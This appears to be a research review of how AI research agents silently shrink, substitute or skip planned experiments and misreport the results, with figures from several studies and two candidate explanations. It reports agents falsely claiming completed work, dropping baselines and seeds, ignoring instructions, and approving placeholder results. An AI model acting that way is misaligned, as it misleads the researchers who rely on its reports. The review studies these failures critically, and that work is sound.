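The first versions of the code failed because arrays had the wrong shapes. The program then ran, but extremely slowly, because the planner could handle only one situation at a time and the training loop gave it a whole batch, so the workload grew in proportion to batch size. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps. At that rate it would have needed more than 100 hours, although the planning stage had recommended the experiment as feasible within six hours on one GPU.

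The runs kept hitting the cloud service's time limits, so the agent, Claude Code, rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses the actions and a second estimates how good the current situation is. It noted that the new script kept the "joint optimization" idea and was "vastly more efficient". An engineer might instead have saved the training state at intervals and resumed it in a new session, or fixed how the planner handled batches.

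The saving came from leaving out the tree search, which was half of the idea under test. Even if the new script had beaten the baseline, nobody could have credited the win to the search. The agent also tested both methods with only one seed in FrozenLake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. Both had a catastrophe rate of almost zero, so the baseline left no room for a better method to show an improvement.

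Claude Code recorded the WM-1 switch in its log, so this deviation was reported. The agent that evaluated the output called the change pragmatic and technically sound but a significant deviation, and asked for transparent documentation. It objected in particular to the name "Stochastic-DTS", where DTS stands for differentiable tree search, because the program no longer did a tree search. The training script was still called `train_s_dts.py`, so even a writing agent that checked the code's file names as well as the plan would have found references to tree search in both.

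A substitution can also produce a misleadingly good score. One example involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds relevant passages and a generator, which is a language model, writes an answer from them. According to Yu and colleagues' summary table, the generator failed to compile in a reproduction of RAG, and the agent replaced it with a lookup for exactly matching strings. The lookup matched the expected metrics without any training.

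A lookup that has access to the correct answers, or searches the passages for them, doesn't need to understand the question. Its score shows at most that the retrieved text contained the answer. A real generator can read the right passage and still answer wrongly, so the lookup's score is closer to an upper bound on the system's performance than to a measurement of it.

However, the appendix describes the RAG run differently. In that account, the generator did run, and it answered from what it had learned in training when the retriever failed. It got 1.8% of the answers exactly right in those cases and 42.1% when retrieval worked, but the experiment didn't separate the two. If retrieval had worked on half the questions, for example, the combined score would have been about 22%, which would reflect how often the search index was broken as much as how good the method is. The two accounts are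 hard to reconcile as descriptions of one run, so the lookup is better evidence of what such a substitution would do than of what this agent did.

An agent can also change a result by leaving out a single step. ColBERT, a system for finding relevant documents, depends on training with hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant to a question but aren't. An agent in the same set of reproductions left out the step that collects them. The program still trained and still had ColBERT's architecture, but it couldn't tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that ColBERT is a poor method. This omission makes the method look worse than it is, whereas the substitution in the RAG table's version makes it look better, so readers can't correct for these changes by assuming that every agent's result is inflated.

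### Missing conditions, baselines and seeds

Finally, agents can save time by leaving out some of the runs. Yu and colleagues attribute most incomplete experiments to limits on memory or running time, which end a series of runs early.

Their reproduction of DDIM lost most of its planned comparison in this way. DDIM generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. The older method, DDPM, needs a large number of steps. DDIM skips many of them, and its main claim is that this makes it faster at similar quality. According to the summary table, the agent evaluated one of three required configurations. According to the appendix, it completed four of 12 planned conditions with a single seed. These counts agree if each configuration had four conditions. In both accounts, the agent never ran DDPM.

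Testing whether DDIM is faster than DDPM requires timing both on the same machine, and the agent had timed only DDIM. It could have taken DDPM's time from the original paper, but that figure comes from different hardware. The four finished conditions may be good measurements of DDIM, but they don't test the speed claim.

A missing baseline had a subtler effect in the reproduction of SimCLR, a method that learns to represent images without labels by recognising altered copies of the same picture. The claim being tested was that SimCLR learns better representations than earlier methods. The agent queued the baselines, including an encoder with random parameters, but never ran them. It then concluded that SimCLR performed "above chance", which does not show that it outperforms earlier methods.

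That is a much easier standard. With ten equally common classes, chance is 10%, and a simple classifier trained on the output of a network with random parameters can beat it. The plan included the random encoder to show how much of the score is possible without training the encoder. Without that comparison, a SimCLR score of 50% could mean that the method learned a great deal or hardly anything. The summary table lists SimCLR, along with U-Net, as a case where small scale reversed the paper's conclusion. If the appendix is right that no baseline ran, there was no ranking to reverse, and the table is wrong about SimCLR.

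When some runs fail, the ones that finish are rarely a fair sample of the plan. In the reproduction of PPO, an algorithm for learning by trial and error, all nine planned runs on continuous-control tasks crashed. In these tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), a simulated robot moves by applying forces of any strength to its joints. CartPole, a simple task in which the program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, ran to the end.

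The agent's report claimed success at continuous control based only on results from CartPole. CartPole isn't a continuous-control task, because its only actions are two fixed pushes. This is the clearest unreported deviation among the cases from Yu and colleagues, because they describe both what the report claimed and what the agent ran. The agent also had no results for the two older algorithms that PPO was supposed to beat.

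Skipping some planned experiments can weaken a result even if most of the plan is complete. In the run that Lee and colleagues traced, Claude-Fable-5 never started four planned kernel experiments at the parameter value 6, but it still had results for the same kernel families at 7. It could rank the families at 7, but with only one parameter value tested per family, it could not tell whether a family gets better or worse as the parameter changes, or whether the ranking holds at 6.

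Extra seeds are the easiest runs to drop, because the results table looks the same without them. Suppose each method's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. If the agent runs the new method and the baseline once each, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. With three seeds each, the gap between their mean scores has a standard deviation of √(2/3), or about 0.8 points. A true gain of 2 points is then about 2.4 standard deviations, which is fairly good evidence, instead of 1.4, which is only a hint. Testing on more items doesn't make up for missing seeds, because it measures one trained model more precisely but doesn't show how a model trained with another seed would score.

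### What disclosure can and cannot repair

If the report describes the change, readers can correct for much of the damage. Given the number of test items, they can work out the standard error and see that a 2-point gain on 200 items means little. If they know that PEGASUS started from random parameters, they can ignore its place in the ranking and still learn something about how the architecture performs without pretraining. An experiment on an actor-critic method is legitimate if the paper identifies the method as actor-critic.

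Correcting for a bias is harder than allowing for noise, because readers often know that the change mattered but not by how much. In the illustration with the two error curves, a reader who learns that the agent used 100 examples should no longer believe that the first method is better at 10,000. But the reader has no grounds for preferring the second method either, because the result at 100 could occur whether or not the curves cross.

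An agent that has to cut an experiment can reduce this problem by designing the smaller experiment around the original question. Suppose it measures both methods at 100 and 400 examples, which still takes far less compute than using 10,000. The first method's error falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the second's from 0.40 to 0.25. If the errors follow the form a + b/√n, these four numbers are enough to calculate both curves and predict that the second method wins beyond 400 examples. This prediction depends on the assumed form and on low measurement noise, so it is weaker than a full-size result, but it is far more useful than a single comparison at 100 examples.

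Reporting a deviation doesn't supply a measurement that the agent didn't make. If a paper on DDIM discloses on its first page that the agent never ran DDPM, readers will know what is missing, but they won't know how much faster DDIM is until someone runs DDPM.

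## How often it happens

Nobody has yet measured how often research agents deviate from their plans without reporting it. That would require checking, for each item in a plan, whether the agent carried it out, whether any deviation matters, and what the paper implies about it. Existing studies cover parts of this. In the largest, half of the papers reported work that the agent had never done. In another, about a quarter of the papers came from experiments that departed from the agent's own plan, but some of those papers may have described the experiments correctly.

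### Problems set by scientists

The most recent figures come from *Into the Unknown*, in which Lee and colleagues gave nine agents the same 15 problems. Ten scientists, most of them from US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers. All the problems are in computational science, and only some involve machine learning. Lee and colleagues class three as scientific machine learning, but others also involve training a model, such as a neural network that predicts the energies of molecules.

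The judge, GPT-6-Astra, answered two lists of questions about each paper, its code and its logs. One list covered integrity, for example whether the numbers in the paper trace back to log entries. The judge gave four verdicts on each question, and a paper passed the question only if at least three were passes. To pass on integrity, a paper had to pass every question on the integrity list.

Of the 135 papers, 114 (84%) failed. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. The most common were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), reported numbers that contradict the recorded evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Only two papers presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

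The agents differed widely. The table's last column comes from a separate audit of 64 runs, and the other columns are out of 15 papers per agent.

| Agent | Passed on integrity | Paper and code disagree | False claims of completed work | Audited runs with reduced scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 | not audited |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 of 12 |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | not audited |
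| Claude-Fable-5 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 0 | 15 | 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 3 of 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 5 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 7 |

Lee and colleagues also report results for a looser standard, because one bad answer fails the whole paper under the all-or-nothing standard. The looser one requires a paper to pass only 90% of the questions. GPT-6-Astra meets it on 13 papers, and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5.5 on nine each, but the other six agents still meet it on none. Those six passed between 54% and 67% of the integrity questions on average, so most of their papers failed by a wide margin.

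GPT-6-Astra's result needs more caution because the model graded its own papers along with the others. A model could grade work like its own too leniently, or miss the same mistakes as a judge that it missed as an author. GPT-6-Astra also failed on four papers, but the breakdown of its failures lists only one false claim of completed work and one use of held-out data during development, which account for at most two of the four.

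Lee and colleagues compared the judge with human scientists, who read three papers on their own research problem without knowing which agent had written each one. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers met the research goal, and the judge's verdicts agreed with all 41. This is good evidence that the judge can tell whether a paper meets its goal. It is weaker evidence that it can judge integrity, because the scientists' questions covered goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not whether a paper contradicts its logs.

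The judge was also fairly consistent. It graded each of 52 papers four times and reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% when Claude-Opus-5.5 was the judge. Regrading could still shift a count such as 11 or 6 by a paper or two.

Human auditors checked a smaller set of runs for a narrower fault, reducing the scope of the assigned work without permission. Lee and colleagues read the trajectories of 64 runs chosen at random from an earlier set of 105 submissions and found this fault in 21 of them (33%). Their list of cases includes none by GPT-6-Astra or Claude-Opus-5.5, so the audit leaves out two of the three agents that did best on integrity.

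The three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, whose parameters anyone can download) reduced the scope in 12 of 17 audited runs, compared with nine of 47 for the four proprietary models. The rate also varied with the research problem. Agents reduced the scope in five of the six audited runs on algorithms for learning image filters. Those five include the only cases from Claude-Fable-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

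On the three problems in scientific machine learning, the auditors marked only one of 13 runs for scope reduction. In that run, Claude-Opus-4.8 ran the grid baseline only once, which could not have changed the result. Scope reduction may be less common in machine learning than in the other fields, but the evidence is weak because 11 of the 13 runs came from the proprietary agents, which reduced scope less often overall.

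None of these agents had a deadline. Lee and colleagues compared each agent's longer runs with its shorter ones and found almost no association between running time and the share of integrity questions passed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average association was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18.

### Plans that agents wrote themselves

Zhang and colleagues measured departures from a plan more directly, in a set-up called ResearchArena. In each attempt, an agent received one of 13 areas of computer science, such as computer vision or operating system design, and chose a question within it. The agent then wrote a plan with datasets, baselines and metrics, given its hardware and time limits in advance. Three agents each made three attempts in every area, which gave 39 papers per agent and 117 in all. The agents were Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4,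 and Kimi Code with K2.5.

Two of the researchers found a plan/execution mismatch in 28 of the 117 papers (24%), of which seven were by Claude Code, eight by Codex and 13 by Kimi Code. They examined each paper together with its code, logs and automated reviews, and recorded a mismatch if the agent's experiments diverged from the plan or from the manuscript. Typical cases were a planned baseline missing from the code and a planned ablation (an experiment with one component removed) that the agent never ran.

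The introduction of the same paper gives much higher figures, listing Kimi Code's rates of fabrication and plan mismatch as 77% and 72%. In the detailed results, however, 77% is the share of Kimi Code's papers that contradict their artifacts, 72% is the share with fabricated references, and the rate of plan mismatch is 33%.

An agent that plans more experiments has more to leave out. Kimi Code planned 13.2 experiments per attempt on average, Claude Code 10.6 and Codex only 5.7. Suppose that each planned experiment has the same chance q of going missing, independently of the others. The chance that a plan with n experiments loses at least one is then

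1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Agent | Papers with a mismatch | Planned experiments (n) | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17.9% | 10.6 | 1.8% |
| Codex | 20.5% | 5.7 | 3.9% |
| Kimi Code | 33.3% | 13.2 | 3.0% |

Codex does almost as well as Claude Code per paper but the worst of the agents per planned experiment. The values of q are rough, since one crash can remove several experiments at once and some mismatches are not missing experiments. Even so, a ranking of agents by the share of papers with a mismatch depends partly on how much each agent planned.

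A short plan can also make a small experiment look compliant, because the mismatch rate excludes weak experiments that follow a weak plan. Codex often presented its work as a pilot study. Zhang and colleagues judged 41% of its papers and 26% of Claude Code's to be underpowered, meaning that they had too few datasets, models or seeds.

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but spent the least time, about four hours from idea to paper, compared with 13 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues judged 82% of Kimi Code's papers to be underpowered.

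Mismatches occurred in 16 of 72 papers (22%) from areas that need a GPU and 12 of 45 (27%) from other areas. The overall rate was therefore no higher in GPU areas, although memory shortages and longer training might be expected to cause more mismatches there. Claude Code had a higher rate in GPU areas and Codex a lower one, but both patterns are based on only a few papers.

### Reproductions of published methods

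When an agent reproduces a published experiment, the plan comes from the original paper. Yu and colleagues report the results of 30 such runs, one for each of 30 methods:

| Category | Runs |
|---|---|
| Clean | 13 |
| Incomplete | 16 |
| Silent change to the protocol | 6 |
| Core part of the method or comparison missing | 5 |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 |
| Results saved under unexpected names | 2 |

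The categories overlap, so the 17 runs that were not clean have 33 labels between them. Sixteen of them were incomplete.

Some labels don't describe a departure from the plan. Two runs saved their results under names that the checking software didn't expect, which is a formatting error. Another run, a reproduction of an image generator called Improved DDPM, is among the five labeled as missing a core part. Its training was unstable and it didn't show the expected improvement, but nothing in the description suggests that the agent dropped part of the method.

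Because the sample is small, six silent changes in 30 methods would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 37%, even if the methods were a random sample of machine-learning research. Yu and colleagues selected well-known methods, so the rate for research in general is more uncertain.

Yu and colleagues also scored the runs with their own software, which combines automatic checks with a review by Claude. They compared five systems but do not plainly state which one produced these 30 runs. The appendix suggests that it was their own system, ABE-Ralph, which they designed to prevent unauthorised changes. If so, an agent without such safeguards might deviate more often.

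An older and much higher figure comes from MLR-Bench (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended research tasks taken from workshops at large machine-learning conferences. According to Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. That category is broader than deviation from a plan, since a bug can also invalidate a result. The figure also describes agents from 2025, so it is mainly of historical interest.

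### The rates side by side

The table lists the main rates from the three recent studies. Its last column separates counts of changes to the experiment from counts of inaccurate reports.

| Study | Source of the plan | Judge | What was counted | Rate | Change or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Scientists | GPT-6-Astra | Papers failing any integrity question | 114 of 135 (84%) | Mostly report |
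| Lee and colleagues | Scientists | GPT-6-Astra | Mismatch between paper and code | 90 of 135 (67%) | Report |
| Lee and colleagues | Scientists | GPT-6-Astra | False claims of completed work | 68 of 135 (50%) | Report |
| Lee and colleagues | Scientists | The researchers | Unauthorised scope reduction | 21 of 64 (33%) | Change |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent | Two researchers per paper | Plan/execution mismatch | 28 of 117 (24%) | Mostly change |
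| Zhang and colleagues | The agent | Two researchers per paper | Paper contradicts its artifacts | about 44 of 117 (38%) | Report |
| Yu and colleagues | Published papers | Their own software | Incomplete experiments | 16 of 30 (53%) | Change |
| Yu and colleagues | Published papers | Their own software | "Silent" protocol changes | 6 of 30 (20%) | Change, silence mostly undocumented |

The combined rate of scope reductions, plan mismatches and silent protocol changes, 55 cases in 211 runs (26%), does not describe any real group of agents or experiments.

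Deviation rates can't be compared directly, partly because the plans differ too much. A scientist's specification contains many detailed requirements, whereas an agent's own plan may list six experiments. If an agent meets each requirement 99% of the time, then by the formula above it will break at least one in about 10% of plans with ten requirements and 63% of plans with a hundred.

A combined rate also depends on which agents the researchers included. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, 47 of the 64 runs came from proprietary agents. If half had come from open-weight agents and each group's rate of scope reduction had stayed the same, the combined rate would have been about 45% instead of 33%.

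The judges also applied different standards, so comparing rates across studies can be misleading. In ResearchArena, Codex with GPT-5.4 contradicted its artifacts in 5% of its papers. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6-Sol, a later model from the same company, had a mismatch between paper and code in five of 15 papers (33%). The rate for Claude models rose from 31% with Opus 4.6 in the first study to 100% with Opus 4.8 in the second. A harder test and a stricter judge in the second study are a much more likely explanation than both companies' models becoming several times less accurate.

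### Which figures measure silence

Lee and colleagues found false claims of completed work in half of the papers. Readers of such a paper believe that an experiment or check took place when it didn't. These false claims are the closest measure of how often agents leave deviations unreported. A high rate of incomplete experiments does not show that agents hide anything.

However, this count can include claims unrelated to the plan, such as a claim about an extra check that nobody asked for. It can also miss other kinds of unreported deviations. For example, a paper that reports 50,000 images when the configuration file specifies 5,000 might count only as a mismatch between paper and code. The true rate of unreported deviations could therefore be lower or higher than 50%.

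The 21 scope reductions are cases where the agent did less than the scientist had asked, whether or not it reported this. In at least two of these runs, Claude-Opus-4.8's on quantum circuits and GLM-5.3's on collision cascades, the agent recorded the change somewhere. The judge also found unmet method or protocol requirements in 120 of the 135 papers, but an agent can fail such a requirement and still report the failure.

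In ResearchArena, the plan mismatches are mostly changes to the experiment, while the contradictions between paper and artifacts are inaccurate reports. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many papers had both problems, but their figures limit the possible number. The 5%, 31% and 77% of papers that contradict their artifacts are two, 12 and 30 papers out of 39.

| Agent | Plan mismatch | Paper contradicts artifacts | Papers with both |
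|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 8 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 12 | 0 to 7 |
| Kimi Code | 13 | 30 | 4 to 13 |

At least four of Kimi Code's 39 papers must have had both problems, because 13 had one and 30 had the other. Across all three agents, between four and 22 of the 117 papers (3% to 19%) had both. Even a paper with both may not contain an unreported deviation, since the false statement could concern a different part of the experiment.

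The limits are most informative for Codex. Of its eight papers with a plan mismatch, at least six did not contradict their artifacts, so in most cases Codex changed the experiment without making a false statement about what it had run. Some of those papers may still have misled readers by omitting a planned comparison without saying so.

Yu and colleagues define silent changes as ones that the agent leaves out of its final report, but they clearly document misreporting in only one of the six cases they list. In that case, which involved PPO, the agent falsely claimed success. They don't describe what the agent reported in the other five. They give smaller batches and fewer epochs as examples of silent changes, but most of the six cases are of other kinds, such as a missing training step or a wrongly configured test.

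The 16 incomplete runs are just as hard to interpret, because the paper defines them in two ways. In one definition, the agent stops early but claims full validation, which would make every such run a misreport. The definition in the appendix requires only that compute limits ended the experiment early, which an agent could disclose. The breakdown does not show how many of the 16 agents claimed to have finished.

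Researchers could get a better estimate from existing material. Lee and colleagues have released their agents' trajectories, and Zhang and colleagues have released all 117 papers with their code and logs. Researchers could go through each plan and compare each item the agent didn't follow with the corresponding passage in the paper.

### Newer models

The best evidence on whether newer models deviate less comes from comparisons within *Into the Unknown*, where every agent faced the same problems and the same judge. Between OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6-Sol, and GPT-6-Astra, the number of papers that passed on integrity rose from six to 11, mismatches between paper and code fell from five to none, and false claims of completed work fell from four to one.

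Anthropic's Opus models improved less steadily. From Claude-Opus-4.8 to Claude-Opus-5, the number of papers with false claims of completed work rose from 9 to 11, and the share of integrity questions passed fell from 65% to 60%. With Claude-Opus-5.5, the number of such papers fell to 2 and the share of questions passed rose to 90%.

These are large improvements, but 15 papers per agent is a small sample. Even if 18% of an agent's papers didn't match their code, a sample of 15 would contain no mismatches about one time in 20. GPT-6-Astra's result also depends on grades it gave its own work.

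Anthropic's models improved more at accurate reporting than at the research itself. From Claude-Opus-5 to Claude-Opus-5.5, the share of integrity questions passed rose by 31 percentage points, while the share passed on the scientists' other requirements rose by 13. For OpenAI's two models, both shares rose by about nine points.

The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, passed the integrity assessment in 11 papers, but only one of its papers contained everything the task required, and none met all of the scientist's conditions for success.

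## First explanation: the agent loses track of the plan

An agent that skips planned runs and then reports that everything is finished may have lost track of the runs it skipped. It works for hours or days, writes many files and can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has many chances to lose a detail of the plan. If this is the usual cause, better record-keeping would prevent most unreported deviations.

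The explanation has four premises:

1. The plan stops guiding the agent. Its text may drop out of the context window, for example when the harness replaces part of the session with a summary. Or the text may still be there, but a habit from training overrides it.
2. In later steps, the agent relies on newer files, such as the launcher and the results file, and doesn't return to the plan.
3. The agent writes its report from those newer files.
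4. The agent therefore never chose to change the experiment or to leave the change out of the report.

The third premise creates a difficulty. Suppose an agent has forgotten that the plan called for three seeds, and writes its paper from a configuration file that lists one. The paper will correctly report one seed. Forgetting produces a false report only in special circumstances. The agent might lose track of the plan while coding but return to it while writing, for example by copying the method section from it. Or it might rely on a newer file that is itself wrong.

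### A checker built from the launcher

In the study by Lee and colleagues, Claude-Fable-5's completion checker was a newer file of this kind. The agent built it from a launcher that listed four kernel families only at the parameter value 7, although the plan also called for them at 6.

The agent needed to know whether every planned run had finished, but its checker tested only whether every run in the launcher had finished. Such a checker can detect a run that crashed, but not one that the agent never added to the launcher. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete. If the launcher's list was correct apart from the omitted runs, the plan contained 45 runs, and the checker should have reported 41 of 45.

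The lost-plan explanation fits this case well, because the agent gained almost nothing from the omission. It had no deadline, and the four runs were less than a tenth of the total. If the parameter sets the size of the problem, the missing runs were also smaller and quicker. An agent trying to save time would have dropped the runs at 7 instead. The agent also took the trouble to write a checker. If it then wrote in its paper that all planned runs had finished, it was repeating a false statement that it had no apparent reason to doubt.

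But the plan may still have been in the context window, which held a million tokens. Lee and colleagues blame the agent's checking and classify the case as "lenient self-verification", which they found in 58 of the 64 runs they audited. The category also includes agents that accepted a result despite evidence against it, so the 58 runs did not necessarily all involve a lost plan.

### Instructions that faded over six days

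In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed two agents through much longer projects. They gave each agent, running Claude-Opus-4.8, the central research question of a different unpublished machine-learning paper. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the data a model was built for.

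Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had instructions about how to work as well as what to study. They were to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, unless a separate agent judged the exploration sufficient. They also had a nine-page limit and a paid credit for an AI reviewing tool. Both agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run and later ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and only one agent used its reviewing credit.

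The agent working on personas also abandoned its own plan to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods. It tested the first, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without returning to the other two. The other agent settled on its main finding about 40 hours earlier than planned.

Kirgis and colleagues call this instruction drift. They attribute it to context rot, a decline in a model's performance as its context fills up, which they say occurred when the harness compacted the session. This is their interpretation of the logs, and it doesn't fit the abandoned exploration plan very well. The agent dropped that plan only five hours into a six-day run, just after an encouraging result, and may well have decided that it had explored enough. It is more likely to have forgotten the page limit, which mattered mainly at the end.

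A software fault provides a rough test. It repeatedly crashed the agents' sessions, and after each crash the harness started a new session with a short summary of the error and a pointer to the project files. Each reset cost the agent accumulated context. The agent working on tables had 14 resets and the one working on personas had five. Suppose that each reset erased 5% of the details the agent still remembered. The first agent would then have lost

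1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

of the details, and the second 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. If lost context were the main cause of the failures, the first agent should have done noticeably worse, but Kirgis and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in both runs. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since there were just two runs, on different questions, and the agents could recover details by rereading their files.

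Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6-Sol in a different harness, which had the agent read a single file of instructions on every turn so that the instructions could not disappear in a summary. The agent still ran experiments too small to support a conclusion and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. However, the account of this run doesn't list ignored instructions among the failures that recurred. Rereading may have kept the agent following its instructions without improving its judgement, but the model and the harness also changed, so the comparison can't show that rereading made the difference.

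The agents' reports are harder to reconcile with the full explanation. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. Subagents, which the main agents used for smaller jobs, invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents, which had been told to double-check this work, caught all five errors before the final drafts. These agents drifted from their instructions but still reported their results accurately, so drift alone doesn't produce a false report.

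### Habits that override the plan

Trehan and Chopra saw both forms of the first premise, a forgotten plan and an overridden one, in their four attempts at autonomous research. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation and two Claude models for coding, all from 2025. One project was about cooperation between game-playing agents, two were about world models, and one was about detecting jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Only the jailbreak project led to a paper, which was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors.

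The coding agent seems to have invented hyperparameters because it forgot the plan. In response, Trehan and Chopra added a configuration file and told the agent in every task prompt to consult it. This helped only partly, because the agent also overrode instructions that were in its prompt.

In the project on the card game Hanabi, the agent kept choosing an old, unmaintained software library despite instructions to use an alternative. When an unrelated error occurred, it blamed the newer library and put the old one back. The agent can't have lost all trace of the instruction, because it was undoing a change made to follow it.

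In the jailbreak project, a similar habit changed the experiment. One dataset stored the context of each harmful request in a separate field, which the agent at first ignored because it assumed the usual format of a prompt and a response. A request without its context tests a safety system differently, but the program still runs normally and the dataset's name stays the same.

The second world-model project contained errors that could not have benefited the agent. The plan was to train a model to reproduce what a vision-language model perceives in an image, rather than every pixel. The agent's code included a `.detach()` call that blocked the training signal, so the part of the model that produces images learned nothing from the new objective, which was the whole idea under test. Leaving out the call would have taken no extra effort. The agent also passed zeros to the baseline in place of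 the real rewards. These may be ordinary bugs, but the agent would have had a good chance of finding them if it had compared its code with the plan.

Trehan and Chopra also provide evidence for the third premise. Their evaluation agent judged experiments from report files that the coding agent had written and did not examine the raw logs. It therefore noticed the positive headline figures but overlooked basic failures. In the jailbreak project, it missed degenerate outputs until a person intervened. An agent that writes a paper from such summaries can repeat their errors without knowing that anything went wrong.

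Trehan and Chopra did not count how often any of this happened, and they caution that four projects can't show how common each failure is.

### Changes lost between agents

When several agents share the work, one may know about a change that the others never learn of. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) describes a system in which a "scientist" agent plans the experiments and interprets the results, a "coder" implements them, and an "auditor" checks the work. The scientist's current argument and results go into a state file, from which other agents write the paper.

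Sun and colleagues use the term "implementation drift" for cases where the coder meets an obstacle, such as a training loop that times out, and substitutes a simpler method instead of finding the cause. The coder does not report the change to the scientist and the experiment continues, so the change can be found only by comparing the code with the plan. The paper-writing agents can then describe the planned method without having seen any sign that it changed.

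This explains why the paper doesn't mention the substitution, but not why the substitution happened. Sun and colleagues class implementation drift as an execution failure, meaning that the agent knows what it is supposed to do but does not do it correctly. By that definition, the coder still knew the plan. It also knew about the substitution, so its failure to tell the scientist needs a separate explanation.

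The same system also lost instructions when agents updated the state file to a new version, because they sometimes overwrote directives that people had written in it. An appendix describes one such episode, in which the researchers had written four research directions into the file and the agents carried out none of them. The auditor approved the project after counting folders and files, although more than 30 results files contained only placeholder values. When the researchers later gave a single model the same files and asked it to decide the next step, it opened the results files and immediately found the problem.

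If this account is accurate, the agents missed the error because they didn't open the workspace files that contained the information needed to catch it. But the Agon system wrote the appendix itself to demonstrate its abilities, so the episode is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

Sun and colleagues' description of implementation drift also may not be independent confirmation of Trehan and Chopra's. The two papers use the same name for this failure and describe several others in nearly the same words.

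### Where the explanation fails

Losing track of the plan is a good explanation for omissions that save the agent little or nothing, such as Claude-Fable-5's four missing runs, but a poor one when the agent announces that it is simplifying the experiment. In the Hanabi project, a note the agent added to its code called it "a quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation of the plan". (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version that works.) The agent therefore remembered the plan and knew that its code fell short of it. The agent that dropped the tree search in WM-1 likewise recorded the switch in its log.

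Lee and colleagues' audit contains more cases of this kind. GLM-5.3 read that it needed 64 filters, estimated the running time, and used 16. More generally, the auditors found insufficient backtracking, where an agent leaves a known shortfall unfixed, in 34 of the 64 runs, so those agents had not lost track of the requirement they failed to meet.

Even in such cases, losing track of the plan may explain why the agent didn't report the change. If the agent wrote the Hanabi paper without reopening the code, it would not have seen the note there. It would then have made the change deliberately but left it out of the paper unintentionally.

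Another objection is that if forgetting were the main cause, some experiments should turn out larger than planned. An agent that forgets the plan called for three seeds could as easily run five as one. But nearly all the cases researchers describe are smaller or simpler than planned. Lee and colleagues' 21 scope reductions can't be used to measure this imbalance, because the auditors looked only for reductions.

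Defenders of this explanation can reply that an agent replaces forgotten details with familiar defaults, which are usually easier. Example code tends to use one seed, a small dataset and a few epochs so that it runs quickly. An agent that has learned from such code would shrink the experiment whenever it forgot the plan, even if it was not trying to save work.

This reply is reasonable, and Trehan and Chopra's projects offer some support for it, because the agent sometimes followed a habit that made its work harder. In the second world-model project, it rewrote the baseline in PyTorch, although the original used a different programming framework. This meant rebuilding the whole baseline, and it introduced many of the errors that ruined the experiment. The old Hanabi library also kept failing. An agent seeking only the easiest route would probably have avoided both the rewrite and the library.

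The reply is less convincing about when agents simplify. If an agent shrinks an experiment because it has forgotten the plan, it should do so whenever it next needs the forgotten detail, whether or not the work is going well. But Trehan and Chopra found that simplification was especially common when long training runs timed out, and Sun and colleagues describe it as a response to obstacles. In WM-1, the agent first implemented the planned method and gave it up only after the run proved far too slow. A slow run makes the plan harder to carry out without making the agent forget it.

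The familiar choices for the number of seeds, the number of epochs and the amount of data usually also take little compute. An agent could therefore run a smaller experiment than planned either because it forgot the plan or because it wanted to save compute. The smaller experiment is weak evidence of forgetting unless the trajectory shows what the agent knew when it reduced the experiment.

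## Second explanation: the agent is rewarded for looking finished

According to this explanation, agents shrink experiments and leave the cuts out of their papers because doing so has been rewarded before, or because they expect it to be rewarded now. An agent that announces a "new strategy" when a run proves too slow still remembers the plan, but it may have learned that a result that looks finished is rewarded more than an unfinished one.

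The pressure to look finished can come from training or from the task at hand. Developers reward a model during training, long before it sees a particular project, and it keeps the habits it learned. The task adds errors, time limits and a grader whose verdict the agent may anticipate. Either source of pressure could lead the agent to change the experiment, leave the change out of its report, or both.

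| Source of pressure | How it could change the experiment | How it could keep the change out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Attempts that ended with a full set of results scored better than attempts that stopped, so the model learned to produce a result of any size. | Papers describing the full experiment scored better than papers admitting to less, so the model learned to describe the full experiment. |
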